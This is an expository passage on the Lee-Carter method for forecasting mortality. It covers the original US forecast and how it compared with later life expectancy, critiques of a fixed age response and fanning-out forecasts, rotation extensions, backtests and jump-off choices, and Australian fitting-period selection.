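Lee and Carter forecast a life expectancy at birth of 86.05 years in 2065 for men and women together, a gain of 10.5 years. Their 95 per cent interval, which included the uncertainty of the drift, ran from about 80.5 to 90 years, or from 5.6 years below the forecast to 3.9 years above it. The interval is lopsided because an index that falls less than expected lowers life expectancy by more than an equally large extra fall raises it. Under the death rates forecast for 2065, 46 per cent of newborns would reach age 90, the same share that would reach age 80 under the rates of 1989.

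The index falls by 27.7 units between 1989 and 2065. This cuts the death rate by 58 per cent at ages 80–84 and by 95 per cent at ages 1–4, though the reduction at ages 1–4 adds little to life expectancy.

The interval covers shocks to the index and the error in the drift, but omits the model's errors at particular ages, e(x,t), and the errors in the estimates of a(x) and b(x). These omissions matter for a forecast of one age group a few years ahead. They matter less for life expectancy over several decades, because errors at different ages partly cancel out, while errors in the index affect all ages at once and grow with time.

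Errors in the model itself could be larger. The interval assumes that the pace of decline from 1900 to 1989 will continue, that the relative pace at different ages will stay the same, and that there will be no pandemic like the 1918 flu. The standard error of 0.069 measures how precisely 89 yearly changes can estimate a constant drift, so it doesn't account for the possibility that the drift will change.

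The Social Security Administration forecast much less improvement, with life expectancy reaching 80.2 years in 2050 (range 77.9 to 83.8), whereas Lee and Carter's method gives 84.3. *The Lee-Carter Model* reports a 95 per cent interval of 80.7 to 87.7 for the method's forecast, counting only the uncertainty from shocks to the index. Lee and Carter worried that the agency would be unprepared for the number of old people per worker that their forecast implied.

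### The forecast and what happened

The forecast did well at first. The gain in life expectancy it predicted from 1989 to 1997 was very close to the actual gain and nearly twice what the Social Security Administration's actuaries had projected.

The later path follows from the drift. The index reaches −18.7 in 2010, −22.0 in 2019 and −23.8 in 2024. Interpolating between the life expectancies given above for particular index values converts these into approximate forecasts:

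| Year | Forecast life expectancy | Official life expectancy |
|---|---|---|
| 1989 | 75.6 (start of forecast) | 75.1 |
| 2010 | about 79 | 78.7 |
| 2019 | about 80 | 78.8 |
| 2024 | about 81 | 79.0 |

The forecast of life expectancy began about half a year too high because the model's fitted death rates for 1989 did not match the observed ones. *The Lee-Carter Model* shows that the forecast rates for 2013 were good overall but too low at ages 20 to 50, where the observed rates had already been above the fitted ones in 1989. Starting from the observed rates of 1989 and applying the same b(x) and drift gave a much closer forecast.

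After 2010 the problem was the trend, because American life expectancy barely changed between 2010 and 2019. Death rates at working ages rose over that period, partly because of drug overdoses. During the pandemic life expectancy fell to 76.4 years in 2021, a little below the model's 95 per cent interval for that year. *New Reports Confirm U.S. Life Expectancy Increased while Drug Overdose Deaths Decreased* (Tsai, 2024) gives 77.5 for 2022. *U.S. Life Expectancy Hits Record High as Drug Overdose Deaths Decline* (2026), a release from the CDC, the American public health agency, gives 79.0 for 2024, the highest American figure on record.

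The 2024 figure is about two years below the central forecast but well inside the 95 per cent interval, which runs from roughly 77 to 84 years when it includes uncertainty in the drift. This is weak support for the interval, because a band seven years wide would contain most plausible outcomes.

The Social Security forecast has probably erred in the opposite direction. It projected a 5.1-year rise in U.S. life expectancy between 1989 and 2050, but life expectancy had already risen 3.9 years by 2024.

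Provisional figures suggest that the gap to Lee and Carter's forecast path narrowed in 2025. Ahmad, Cisewski and Anderson report in *Mortality in the United States* that the age-adjusted death rate, which removes the effect of an ageing population, fell by 4.6 per cent that year. That is about four times the yearly decline that Lee and Carter's drift implies at ages 80–84. The provisional figures do not include life expectancy, though McPhillips wrote for CNN that it was likely to set another record. Part of the recent decline in the death rate is a recovery from the pandemic, so it is weak evidence about the long-run trend.

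Lee later lowered the forecast. As a member of a Social Security advisory panel in 1999, he forecast a life expectancy of 85.2 years for 2070, according to a table in *Literature Review of Long-Term Mortality Projections*. This is almost a year less than the 1992 forecast for 2065. Wilmoth's forecast for 2070, made for the 2003 panel, was 84.4 years. The Social Security Trustees' own 2004 forecast for 2070 was 82.7 years, which was 2.5 years below Lee's but well above the 80.2 that the agency once expected for 2050.

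## When one index is enough: Girosi and King's test on many countries and causes of death

Lee and Carter built their index from American deaths from all causes, but other forecasters soon applied the method to other countries and to single causes of death. Girosi and King measured how much of the change in men's death rates one index can describe. They used 240 data sets, covering all causes together and nine separate causes in each of 24 countries with more than 40 years of observations.

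### How much one index explains

Their measure is the share of variance that the first term of the SVD accounts for, in per cent. Five of the 24 countries show the range:

| Country | All causes | Tuberculosis | Cardiovascular disease | Lung cancer | Homicide | Suicide |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 98 | 97 | 87 | 96 | 74 | 65 |
| United States | 93 | 94 | 90 | 81 | 70 | 91 |
| Sweden | 90 | 82 | 41 | 55 | 37 | 38 |
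| Denmark | 70 | 67 | 39 | 58 | 31 | 48 |
| Iceland | 57 | 54 | 53 | 42 | 40 | 18 |

For all causes the share is at least 90 per cent in 15 of the 24 countries. Of the 216 data sets on single causes, only 23 reach that level, and ten of those are on tuberculosis. (A chart in the same study gives 38 per cent for Swedish lung cancer. That is the table's figure for Swedish suicide, so the chart or the table probably contains a mistake.)

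Adding terms helps in some cases and not in others. For deaths of American men from all causes, two terms explain 97 per cent of the variation and three explain 99. For homicide in Sweden, three terms still explain only 57 per cent.

A share can be low by chance, because an age group with a handful of deaths a year has an erratic death rate, or because death rates at different ages really did move separately. In the second case, a single index misses something a forecaster would want to know. Chance probably explains part of Iceland's low figure, but Girosi and King found no clear relation between a country's population and its share. Finland and Denmark are similar in population size, but their shares for all causes are 92 and 70 per cent. Girosi and King also found no way to tell in advance which countries and causes one index would suit.

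### A random walk for all ages at once

The share of variance describes the fit to past data. To see what the method does in a forecast, Girosi and King combined its two equations, the one for death rates and the one for the index. Subtracting last year's log death rate from this year's removes a(x):

ln m(x,t) − ln m(x,t−1) = b(x)(k(t) − k(t−1)) + e(x,t) − e(x,t−1)

If the index follows a random walk with drift, k(t) − k(t−1) is d + shock(t), which gives

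ln m(x,t) = ln m(x,t−1) + b(x)d + [b(x)shock(t) + e(x,t) − e(x,t−1)]

The log death rate at each age is last year's value plus a constant, b(x)d, plus the random terms in brackets, so it follows a random walk with drift. The general model of this kind also has one drift per age, but its shocks can be related across ages in any way. Lee-Carter is the special case in which the shocks must have the form in brackets.

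Let σ² be the variance of the index's shocks and s² the variance of the errors e(x,t). Within one year, the covariance of the shocks at ages x and y is then

- σ²b(x)b(y) for two different ages,
- σ²b(x)² + 2s² for an age with itself, which is its variance.

In the three-age example, b is (0.5, 0.3, 0.2). If σ is 0.5 and s is 0.02, the covariances are:

| | Young | Middle | Old |
|---|---|---|---|
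| Young | 0.0633 | 0.0375 | 0.0250 |
| Middle | 0.0375 | 0.0233 | 0.0150 |
| Old | 0.0250 | 0.0150 | 0.0108 |

So a shock in the Lee-Carter model either affects one age alone or moves all ages together, in proportion to b(x). Since b(x) also sets each age's rate of decline, the ages whose death rates have fallen fastest must also respond most to common shocks. In Lee and Carter's American estimates, a common shock moves the log death rate at ages 1–4 about 3.5 times as much as at ages 80–84. A heat wave that kills mainly the very old doesn't fit either pattern, and neither does a drug epidemic among people aged 20 to 50.

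With 19 age groups, the general model has 190 separate variances and covariances to estimate, which the Lee-Carter restriction replaces with σ² and s².

The two models differ slightly. A positive error at one age raises that year's change in the log death rate and lowers the next year's by the same amount, whereas the shocks of a pure random walk are independent from year to year. In both models, the central forecast at each age is a straight line.

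### When shocks distort the age response

Girosi and King illustrate the drawback of the restriction with two age groups. Each year is a point on a graph whose axes are the two groups' log death rates. As mortality declines, the points move towards the bottom left. The SVD finds the line along which the points vary most, and Lee-Carter extends that line into the future.

If the yearly shocks are equally large in both groups, the line runs close to the direction of the drift. In their second picture, the vertical shocks are 20 times as large as the horizontal ones, a ratio they chose to make the effect visible. The points then scatter so much vertically that the SVD treats part of the scatter as trend, and the forecast goes in the wrong direction.

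A milder case shows the size of the error. Suppose death rates in groups A and B both fall by 2 per cent a year on average, and the shocks are unrelated, with a standard deviation of 2 per cent in group A and 6 per cent in group B. The forecast declines are then roughly:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| True average decline | 2.0% a year | 2.0% a year |
| Lee-Carter, 10 years of data | 1.2% a year | 2.4% a year |
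| Lee-Carter, 50 years of data | 1.8% a year | 2.1% a year |

The error shrinks with more data because the total decline grows in proportion to the number of years, while the accumulated shocks grow only with the square root of that number. A general random walk estimates the drift at each age from the first and last years, as Lee and Carter did for the index, and would get both declines right on average. Lee-Carter avoids this bias only if the shocks are equally large at all ages and unrelated between ages, or if the largest shocks have the same age pattern as the drift.

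When death rates behave as Lee and Carter's equations describe, both methods are right on average, but Girosi and King expect Lee-Carter to be more precise. The general random walk estimates each age's drift from only the first and last years of data. In an age group with about 25 deaths a year, for example, chance alone moves the death rate by about 20 per cent, so with 50 years of data the drift has a standard error of about 0.6 percentage points a year. Lee-Carter estimates b(x) from all 50 years, which reduces the error to about 0.2 points if the index falls steadily. Forecasters with noisy data therefore gain from Lee-Carter, provided that death rates at different ages move together.

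For large populations the advantage is smaller. Bell's short-term American forecasts, which used a random walk for each age, were no worse than Lee-Carter's, and Girosi and King knew of no evidence about long-term forecasts. They suggest the simpler random-walk model to anyone who only needs a forecast. *Estimating the term structure of mortality* takes up the idea and models log death rates directly as random walks.

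### Why the forecasts fan out

Both models extend a straight line at each age, so they share the long-run weakness of separate forecasts for each age. In Lee-Carter, the gap between the log death rates at ages x and y after h years is

gap in the jump-off year + h × d × (b(x) − b(y))

Unless the two ages have the same b(x), the second part grows every year without limit. If the gap is closing at the start, the lines eventually cross and then move apart.

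This happens in Lee and Carter's published American values. The model's death rate at ages 15–19 is 1.9 times the rate at ages 1–4 in 1989 and 11 times in 2065. The infant death rate is about 14 times the rate at ages 15–19 in 1989 and four times in 2065. If the forecast were extended, the infant rate would fall below the rate at ages 15–19 in about 2153.

Girosi and King prove a more general result, measuring how jagged an age pattern is by the average squared difference between its values at neighbouring ages. After subtracting a(x), the log death rate at age x is b(x)k(t), so the difference between neighbours is k(t) times the difference in their b(x), and the average squared difference is k(t)² times a fixed number. This average is zero when the index is zero, near the middle of the fitting period, and grows as the index moves away from zero in either direction.

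The same holds if the measure gives some ages more weight than others, or if the forecaster compares the rates with some other fixed age pattern. Any forecast that runs long enough moves away from that pattern. Reversing the order of the years does not remove the effect, because the lines then fan out into the past. Girosi and King therefore call the effect a property of the model, not of the data.

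They forecast from data for 1950–2000 up to 2060, and several of the results are hard to believe:

- Among New Zealand men, the lines for all causes cross, and 20-year-olds end up with a higher death rate than 40-year-olds.
- For suicide among American men, the lines for different ages converge, cross and fan out again, so the forecast age pattern is the reverse of the observed one.
- Cervical cancer in Britain loses its usual pattern, in which death rates rise with age and then level off after menopause.

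Male deaths in transport accidents in Portugal were the only case they found in which the lines stayed almost parallel.

### How much the distortion matters

Two of the three examples above are forecasts for single causes of death, and Lee and Carter advised against using the method routinely for those. The New Zealand forecast is harder to discount, because it covers all causes of death in a rich country with good records.

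Girosi and King also accept that the method may be adequate over fairly short periods. For Hungarian men, the jaggedness of the forecast falls until about 2040 and then rises. In the American example, the ratio of the death rate at ages 15–19 to that at ages 1–4 rises from 1.9 to 2.4 in ten years, which is noticeable but not absurd.

The distortion is also small at the ages where most people die. Lee and Carter's b(x) is 0.029 at ages 60–64 and 0.031 at ages 80–84, so the ratio between these two death rates changes by only about 5 per cent between 1989 and 2065. Fanning out would be of little concern to a pension fund using the American forecast for 2065, but it would be a problem for a health ministry planning child services.

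### Letting the age response change

The United Nations Population Division had to project death rates to 2100 for 196 countries and areas, far enough ahead for fanning out to matter. Li, Lee and Gerland (2013) proposed a remedy called rotation in *Extending the Lee-Carter Method to Model the Rotation of Age Patterns*. Ronald Lee co-authored the original method, and Li and Gerland worked at the Division. Rotation gradually changes the b(x) curve so that the decline in mortality slows at young ages and speeds up at old ones, as several researchers had already observed in rich countries.

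Li and colleagues first applied the ordinary Lee-Carter method to 1950–2010 data for the 20 populations with the highest life expectancy, and calculated the ratio of infant mortality to the death rate at ages 15–19. The median ratio was about 11 in 2008. By 2098 the forecast ratio was below 1 in Hong Kong, Finland, Ireland, Singapore and Spain, and below 2 in seven more populations. No country has recorded a ratio below 1. They also cite evolutionary theory, which predicts that death rates fall from birth to the teens and then rise.

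Their method has four steps:

1. Fit Lee-Carter as usual and forecast life expectancy.
2. Construct an "ultimate" age response. For all ages below 65 it is the average of the ordinary b(x) over ages 15–64. Above 65 it keeps the shape of the ordinary b(x), scaled to join on at 65, and then every value is rescaled so that the sum is 1. *Age-Specific Mortality and Fertility Rates for Probabilistic Population Projections* (2015) gives the formula.
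3. Move from the ordinary b(x) to the ultimate one as forecast life expectancy rises from 80 to 102 years. The weight on the ultimate values is w = √(½[1 + sin(π(e(0) − 91)/22)]), which is 0.35 at a life expectancy of 85 and 0.71 at 91.
4. Recalculate the index so that life expectancy in each year is the same as in step 1.

When b(x) is the same at every age below 65, all these death rates fall by the same percentage and the ratios between them stay constant. The authors chose 102 as the end point because it gave an average ratio of infant to teenage mortality of 7.8 in 2098, close to the level of about 7.7 at which past ratios seemed to be levelling off. Above age 65 the lines still fan out, because b(x) keeps falling with age, but this only makes mortality rise more steeply with age.

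Rotation changes the forecast death rates substantially for Japan, where life expectancy was already 82.7 in 2008. It barely changes the 2048 rates for the United States, where life expectancy was forecast to reach 80 only in 2028. Because of step 4, rotation redistributes the decline in death rates between ages without changing life expectancy. *Lifespan Disparity as an Additional Indicator for Evaluating Mortality Forecasts* points out that the rotated version may therefore underestimate future gains in life expectancy, as the original does.

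### Is rotation real, and does it improve forecasts?

Li and Kim (2023), in *Rotation in age patterns of mortality decline*, objected that most of this procedure depends on judgement: the choice of ultimate values, starting and end points, and weights. They also found it circular to take life expectancy from a model without rotation. The rotated method gives no forecast intervals, and the rates of decline jump in the year when rotation begins.

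Their own model has two indices:

ln m(x,t) = a(x) + g(t) + c(x)r(t) + e(x,t)

The index g(t) moves all ages equally. The index r(t) has fallen over time, and because c(x) is positive for the young and negative for the old, this fall has made mortality decline faster at young ages than at old ones. If r(t) falls more and more slowly, the gap between these rates of decline shrinks, which is called rotation. Li and Kim tested for such a slowdown in 17 rich countries together, using data for 1950–2010. They found it at the 1 per cent significance level for both sexes, as long as they left out ages above 88 for men and 92 for women.

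The evidence depends on pooling many countries. When they drew random groups of five countries, the test detected rotation in 69 per cent of the groups for men and 24 per cent for women. They also report that Vékás found significant rotation in 11 of 28 populations tested one at a time. Rotation looks like a real tendency among rich countries as a group, but forecasters often won't be able to confirm it with data from one country.

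Chen, Shi and Shu (2023), in *Managing Mortality and Aging Risks with a Time-Varying Lee–Carter Model*, tested whether letting b(x) change over time makes forecasts more accurate. They estimated a separate b(x) for each year by repeating the SVD with more weight on nearby years, then let the values for all ages converge in the forecast. Eventually every age improves at the same rate and the gaps between log death rates stay bounded, a property called age coherence. Liu and Shi (2023) write in *Extensions of the Lee–Carter model to project the data‐driven rotation* that the original method and almost all its extensions lack age coherence.

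They fitted the models to 15 countries for 1950–2000 and forecast 2001–2019. The root mean squared error of the log death rates (the square root of the average squared error) was 0.258 for Lee-Carter and about 0.220, or 15 per cent lower, for the two versions with a changing b(x). Both versions were more accurate than Lee-Carter in every country except Britain. This is good evidence that a fixed b(x) makes forecasts less accurate even within 20 years, though it comes from a single jump-off year and concerns log death rates, not life expectancy.

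Chen and colleagues keep the original index and do not hold life expectancy fixed, so moving the decline in death rates towards old ages raises their life expectancy forecasts for 2100. The forecast for Sweden is 94.6 years, against 90.1 with Lee-Carter, and the forecast for Australia is 94.4, against 92.3. Most of the extra years depend on the assumption that all ages will eventually improve at the same pace, which a 19-year backtest is too short to test well.

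## Lee and Miller's backtests and their three changes

Two decades before Chen and colleagues ran their backtest from a single jump-off year, Lee and Miller (2001) tested the method from many past years. *Evaluating the Performance of the Lee-Carter Method for Forecasting Mortality* compares the forecasts the method would have made in those years with later life expectancy and with the official forecasts of the time. The errors Lee and Miller found led them to change three details of the method. According to Booth and colleagues, this revised version was in wide use by 2006, and Lee himself called it simply the Lee-Carter method.

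### Forecasts from past years

Lee and Miller re-estimated the model for each jump-off year, and the forecasts tended to underpredict gains in life expectancy. Even so, every forecast from 1945 onwards came within two years of actual US life expectancy in 1998. Lee (2004) adds in *Quantifying Our Ignorance* that the long-term forecasts were also too low in several other countries.

Later tests showed the same bias. Most life expectancy forecasts in the Social Security working paper on 16 countries were too low. *Multi-dimensional Mortality (MDMx)* (2026), which proposes a rival model, reports that 1,914 Lee-Carter forecasts were 1.2 years too low on average, although its test left out the adjustment of the index.

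The 95 per cent intervals contained the actual life expectancy 97 per cent of the time, but they were too wide for forecasts up to 40 years ahead and too narrow for those more than 50 years ahead. The overall figure doesn't show this because most forecasts in such a backtest are short. Forecasting from every year between 1945 and 1997 and checking each year up to 1998 would give 1,431 comparisons, of which 1,340 would be for forecasts of at most 40 years and only six for forecasts of more than 50. The comparisons also all draw on the same half-century of history, so they are far from independent. Social Security makes forecasts 75 years ahead, which is in the range where the intervals were too narrow.

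### The comparison with Social Security

Social Security's Trustees, the board that reports on the system's finances every year, also underpredicted the gains, and by more than the Lee-Carter method did. *Literature Review of Long-Term Mortality Projections* lists the errors in their forecasts of life expectancy at birth in 2000, in years:

| Year of forecast | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| 1952 | −2.6 | −3.9 |
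| 1966 | −3.7 | −3.0 |
| 1974 | −5.0 | −2.5 |
| 1980 | −1.2 | +1.8 |
| 1990 | −1.4 | +0.5 |
| 1999 | −0.2 | +0.2 |

The demographer S. Jay Olshansky attributed these errors to reliance on recent trends. Death rates above age 65 fell by only 0.24 per cent a year from 1954 to 1968, then by 1.78 per cent a year until 1982, and by 0.47 per cent a year from 1982 to 2000. In the 1970s the Trustees extrapolated the slow decline of the previous two decades, and in the early 1980s they extrapolated the fast decline of the 1970s. A drift estimated over many decades averages the fast and slow periods. Olshansky, however, concluded that extrapolation is unreliable.

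The apparent size of Lee-Carter's advantage depends on how the forecasts are weighted. Lee and Miller gave each decade since 1950 equal weight, because otherwise the many short forecasts would have outweighed the few long ones. The Trustees' forecasts since 1980 were much more accurate, partly because their errors had less time to grow. All of them were too low for men and too high for women, so the errors partly cancel when the sexes are combined.

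The comparison also gives Lee-Carter an advantage that weighting cannot remove. Lee and Carter chose a long base period and a constant drift around 1990, when they knew that the slowdown of the 1950s and 1960s had ended, which the Trustees did not know in 1966. The method also does not beat every official forecast. Britain's Government Actuary's Department found its own procedure more accurate than a variant of Lee-Carter because its procedure allowed for the unusually fast fall in death rates among people born between 1925 and 1945.

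The backtests nevertheless influenced federal advisers. According to Girosi and King, who cite Lee and Miller, two advisory panels recommended that Social Security use the Lee-Carter method or one consistent with it.

### The jump-off error of 1989

Lee and Miller also checked the original forecast against new data for 1990 to 1997. The main error was the mismatch between fitted and observed death rates in 1989, which equalled 0.6 years of life expectancy. Lee later wrote that life expectancy in the original forecast rose by 0.144 years per calendar year, so this mismatch equalled about four years of forecast gains.

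Lee and Carter had noticed the mismatch in 1992 but expected it to matter little, since it mainly affected ages with very low death rates. They had also adjusted the index so that the model reproduced each year's total deaths, but a model can do that and still get life expectancy wrong. In the second version of the three-age example, the model with an index of 0.517 reproduces the total of 6,388 deaths in year 1, but it has 16 deaths too few among the young, 3 too few in the middle group and 19 too many among the old. If the young are under 40, the old are 65 or over, and the death rate is constant within each group, the observed rates give a life expectancy of 72.7 years and the fitted rates 73.0. The fitted figure is higher because a death before 40 takes away many more years of life than a death after 65. The American misfit of 1989 at ages 20 to 50 was of the same kind.

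### Matching life expectancy instead of deaths

Lee and Miller therefore had to address both the error and the data that the adjustment required. Matching total deaths requires population counts for every age in every year. Life expectancy depends only on death rates, so they adjusted the index to match it instead.

For each year, a computer tries values of k(t), converting a(x) + b(x)k(t) into death rates and building a life table each time, until the table's e(0) matches the observed one. As with total deaths, only one value fits if every b(x) is positive. In the example this value is 0.565, between the 0.600 from the SVD and the 0.517 that matches total deaths. It reproduces life expectancy exactly but gives about 1 per cent too many deaths.

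This adjustment corrects the overall level of mortality in the jump-off year, but the fitted rates at individual ages can still be wrong.

### Starting from the observed rates

To remove the remaining error, Lee and Miller started the forecast from the death rates observed in the jump-off year T and used the model only for the changes after it:

ln m(x,T+h) = ln m(x,T) + b(x)(k(T+h) − k(T))

A forecaster replaces a(x), which was an average, with the observed log death rates of the jump-off year and shifts the index so that it is zero in that year. The age response b(x) and the drift stay the same.

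In the first version of the three-age example, the fitted death rate of the old in year 4 was 0.0443. Suppose that the observed rate was 0.047. With a b(x) of 0.2 and a drift of −0.4, the rate falls by a factor of exp(−0.08), or 0.923, every year. The two starting points give these forecasts:

| Start of forecast | Year 4 | Year 5 | Year 14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted rate | 0.0443 | 0.0409 | 0.0199 |
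| Observed rate | 0.0470 | 0.0434 | 0.0211 |

If the forecast starts from the fitted rate, the death rate falls 13 per cent in one year, from 0.047 to 0.0409. The trend accounts for only 8 per cent, and the rest is the jump-off error.

The two forecasts differ by 6 per cent in every later year, but the absolute gap between them halves by year 14 because the rates are falling. Booth and colleagues point out that the effect of a jump-off error on life expectancy shrinks in the same way, whereas an error in the trend accumulates. If the death rate of the old falls by 7 per cent a year when the forecast assumed 8, the error passes 6 per cent after about six years. The choice of jump-off rates therefore matters most for short forecasts. In the ten-country comparison by Booth and colleagues, observed rates generally gave smaller errors than fitted ones.

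Booth and colleagues defend starting a forecast from observed rather than fitted rates, arguing that anyone who adjusts the index has already given up the statistically best fit. The practice has lasted. For instance, *Compositional data analysis for modelling and forecasting mortality using the α-transformation* (2025) uses a quite different model of deaths by age but also starts from the last observed values.

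### When the last year is unusual

*The Lee-Carter Model* reports that Lee and Carter at first hesitated to give a single year so much weight. If a severe influenza winter caused the rate of 0.047, every later forecast for the old will be about 6 per cent too high, and a pandemic year would be an extreme case of the same problem.

Chance irregularities between ages also carry over into the forecast. If the observed rate at ages 75–79 is out of line with the rates at neighbouring ages in the jump-off year, the bump reappears in every forecast year. *Age-Specific Mortality and Fertility Rates for Probabilistic Population Projections* shows that smoothing the observed rates removes such bumps but creates a new gap between the last observed rate and the first forecast.

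A common remedy is to average the log death rates of the last two or three years. The average belongs to the middle of those years, so the index has to be zero there instead of in the last year. In the example, the observed death rates of the old in years 2, 3 and 4 are 0.0520, 0.0480 and 0.0470, and averaging their logs gives a rate of 0.0490. Two years of decline from year 3 give a forecast of 0.0417 for year 5. This forecast includes a third of the deviation in year 4, while a forecast from the last observed rate includes all of it.

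In *Comparing strategies for matching mortality forecasts to the most recently observed data*, Stoeldraijer, van Duin and colleagues (2018) tested these options on data from eight western European countries. They fitted the Lee-Carter model to data from 1960 to 2005, then added one year at a time up to 2014, forecasting life expectancy at age 65 each time. Besides accuracy, they measured stability, meaning how much the forecast for 2020 changed with each added year. Stability matters in countries such as Finland and the Netherlands, which link pensions to forecast life expectancy, because people planning their retirement need a pension age that does not change with every update.

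| Jump-off rates | Mean absolute error, 1 year ahead | Mean absolute error, 5 years ahead | Standard deviation of the revisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted | 0.28 | 0.38 | 0.22 |
| Last observed year | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.16 |
| Average of 2 years | 0.13 | 0.24 | 0.10 |
| Average of 3 years | 0.14 | 0.26 | 0.10 |
| Average of 5 years | 0.19 | 0.32 | 0.08 |

All figures are in years of life expectancy at 65, averaged over the eight countries. A two-year average loses almost no accuracy and makes the forecast much more stable. Longer averages lose accuracy quickly and add little further stability.

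The results differed greatly between countries. In Britain, forecasts one year ahead had an error of 0.56 years when they started from fitted rates and 0.13 years when they started from observed rates, because mortality had recently fallen faster than the model's trend. In Belgium, the model fitted recent years almost perfectly, and starting from fitted rates gave the most accurate forecast for the first year. Stoeldraijer and colleagues advise forecasters to check the model's errors in recent years before choosing the starting rates, and to avoid provisional data for the jump-off year. All eight countries had fairly regular trends, so the results may not apply to eastern Europe, where mortality followed a very different course.

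### Starting the fitting period in 1950

Better jump-off rates do not correct a wrong trend, and Lee and Miller found that the age pattern of decline had changed. Their estimates of b(x) for 1900–1950 and 1950–1995 gave different curves. In a chapter of *Perspectives on Mortality Forecasting III*, Lee describes the change as a tilting of b(x). Death rates fell much faster among the young than among the old in the first half of the century, but fell at similar rates across ages above 20 in the second half. He found a similar tilt in Sweden, France, Canada and Japan.

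The tilt explains why the backtests underpredicted life expectancy. A model fitted to the early decades forecasts too little decline in death rates among older people and puts most of the decline among the young, where by the 1950s it could add little to life expectancy.

Lee and Miller therefore started the fitting period in 1950. The shorter period also leaves out the 1918 influenza and both world wars. The index remained simple to forecast. Where a more complicated time series model fitted it better than a random walk with drift, the forecasts differed only slightly.

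The choice of period makes a noticeable difference for old people. Death rates above 65 fell by 0.73 per cent a year between 1900 and 2000 and by 0.91 per cent a year between 1950 and 2000. Over 75 years, the first pace would lower them by 42 per cent and the second by 50 per cent. These figures use only the first and last years of each period, as the drift formula does. A line fitted through all the years gives 0.84 per cent a year for the century, which narrows the gap considerably.

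Supporters of starting in 1950 argue that earlier data on old people are poor, and that heart disease and cancer had replaced infections as the main causes of death by 1950. Social Security's actuaries objected that the period since 1950 includes an unusually rapid fall in death rates from 1968 to 1982. They attributed it largely to Medicare and Medicaid, the public health insurance programmes for the old and the poor, which the country could introduce only once.

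A shorter period also makes the drift less certain. With 39 yearly changes instead of 89, and shocks as large as in Lee and Carter's series, the combined standard deviation of the index in 2065 would be about 9.8 instead of 7.7. Shocks have probably been smaller since 1950, which would offset part of this increase.

With their revised method, Lee and Miller forecast an American life expectancy of 86.2 years in 2075, about the level that Lee and Carter had forecast for 2065.

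### The G7 countries

The 1950 start came from Tuljapurkar, Li and Boe (2000), in *A universal pattern of mortality decline in the G7 countries*. They fitted the Lee-Carter model separately to Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Britain and the United States, using data for 1950 to 1994. In all seven countries the index fell in almost a straight line. This was the best evidence so far that the steady American decline was not due to chance, and that a random walk with drift could serve as a standard part of the method.

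Their forecasts of life expectancy in 2050 were higher than the official ones in every country. According to a press release from the National Institute on Aging (2000), the American agency that funded the work, the gap ranged from 1.3 years for Britain to 8 years for Japan. For the United States they forecast 82.9 years, compared with 84.3 under the original method and 81.2 in the Trustees' report of 2004.

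Death rates at individual ages can decline unevenly even when the index falls in a straight line. Lee plotted the log death rates of Swedish women since 1861 and found that the rates at most ages fell quickly in some periods and slowly in others, even in the last fifty years. He thought the method works by picking out average tendencies, and he could not explain why the index had been so regular.

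The American researcher Kevin White objected to forecasting each country on its own. In the G7 forecasts, the gap in life expectancy between Japan and the United States widens to 8 years by 2050, almost twice the largest gap between any two G7 countries in the 1980s and 1990s. White found that rich countries tend to converge, with those furthest behind catching up fastest. Lee also found convergence, estimating from 18 countries that on average a country closed 6 to 8 per cent of its gap to the world's highest life expectancy each year, which halves the gap in about ten years. He concluded that future forecasts should treat each country as part of an international trend.

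## Australia, 1907 to 1999: Booth, Maindonald and Smith choose the fitting period

When Heather Booth, John Maindonald, Len Smith and a colleague fitted the Lee-Carter model to Australian data for 1950 to 1994, the index k(t) clearly departed from the straight line that Tuljapurkar, Li and Boe had found in the G7 countries. In their 2002 study, Booth and colleagues kept the assumption of a straight line and looked for the years in which it held. Their version of the method uses a statistical rule to choose the fitting period and adjusts the index to fit the deaths at each age.

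### Why the index was not a straight line

Two separate changes raised Australian life expectancy from 57 years in 1901–10 to 78 in 1995–97. Deaths from infectious diseases fell, mainly among the young and in the first half of the century. Deaths from chronic diseases, which occur at older ages, increased until about 1970 and then decreased. In the 1960s the two trends roughly cancelled out, and mortality barely changed.

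A Lee-Carter forecast assumes that the mortality index has a constant drift and that the age response b(x) stays fixed. Neither held in Australia over the century. The index fell, stalled and then fell quickly. Mortality fell most among the young in one period and among the old in another, so b(x) changed. Lee and Miller had handled a changing b(x) by starting in 1950, but in Australia that period still includes the stagnant 1960s.

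Booth and colleagues assumed that the index should fall in a straight line and searched for the starting year S from which it did. They could have searched for a period with a steady b(x) instead, but there is no theory of what b(x) should look like.

Their data were death rates for men and women together from 1907 to 1999, in the same 19 age groups that Lee and Carter had used. The fitting period always ended in 1999. For every possible S they took these steps:

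1. Fit the Lee-Carter model to the years S to 1999 by SVD.
2. Adjust k(t) in each year to fit the deaths at each age.
3. Draw a straight line through the adjusted index.
4. Measure how badly the model fits the deaths, first with the adjusted index and then with the straight line.
5. Compare the two results.

### Adjusting the index to the deaths at each age

Lee and Carter had adjusted k(t) to match each year's total deaths. Booth and colleagues instead assume that the deaths at each age follow a Poisson distribution with the average

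D′(x,t) = N(x,t) exp(a(x) + b(x)k(t))

Here N(x,t) is the population aged x. They keep the SVD's a(x) and b(x), and for each year choose the k(t) that minimises the deviance, a standard measure of the distance between observed and fitted counts:

deviance(t) = 2 Σ [ D′ − D + D × ln(D / D′) ]

D is the observed number of deaths at age x in year t, D′ is the fitted number, and the sum runs over all ages. The deviance is zero when every fitted count equals the observed one. The deviance is very close to the more familiar chi-squared statistic, Σ (D − D′)²/D′, which Booth and colleagues use to report their results.

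Year 1 of the second version of the three-age example shows how the deviance weights the ages. With the SVD's index of 0.600, the fitted rate is 2 per cent off in all three groups. That error contributes 0.11 to the deviance for the young, with 275 deaths, 0.24 for the middle group, with 587, and 2.23 for the old, with 5,526. The weight of each age is roughly its number of deaths. The four ways of setting the index compare as follows:

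| What the index fits | k | Young | Middle | Old | Total | Deviance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observed deaths | | 275 | 587 | 5,526 | 6,388 | |
| Log death rates (SVD) | 0.600 | 270 | 599 | 5,637 | 6,506 | 2.6 |
| Life expectancy | 0.565 | 265 | 592 | 5,598 | 6,456 | 1.4 |
| Deaths at each age | 0.533 | 261 | 587 | 5,562 | 6,410 | 1.0 |
| Total deaths | 0.517 | 259 | 584 | 5,545 | 6,388 | 1.1 |

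The index that minimises the deviance gives 22 deaths too many. Booth and colleagues accept this small error in the total to better fit the distribution of deaths by age. They also get a criterion with known weights, which they need to compare fitting periods.

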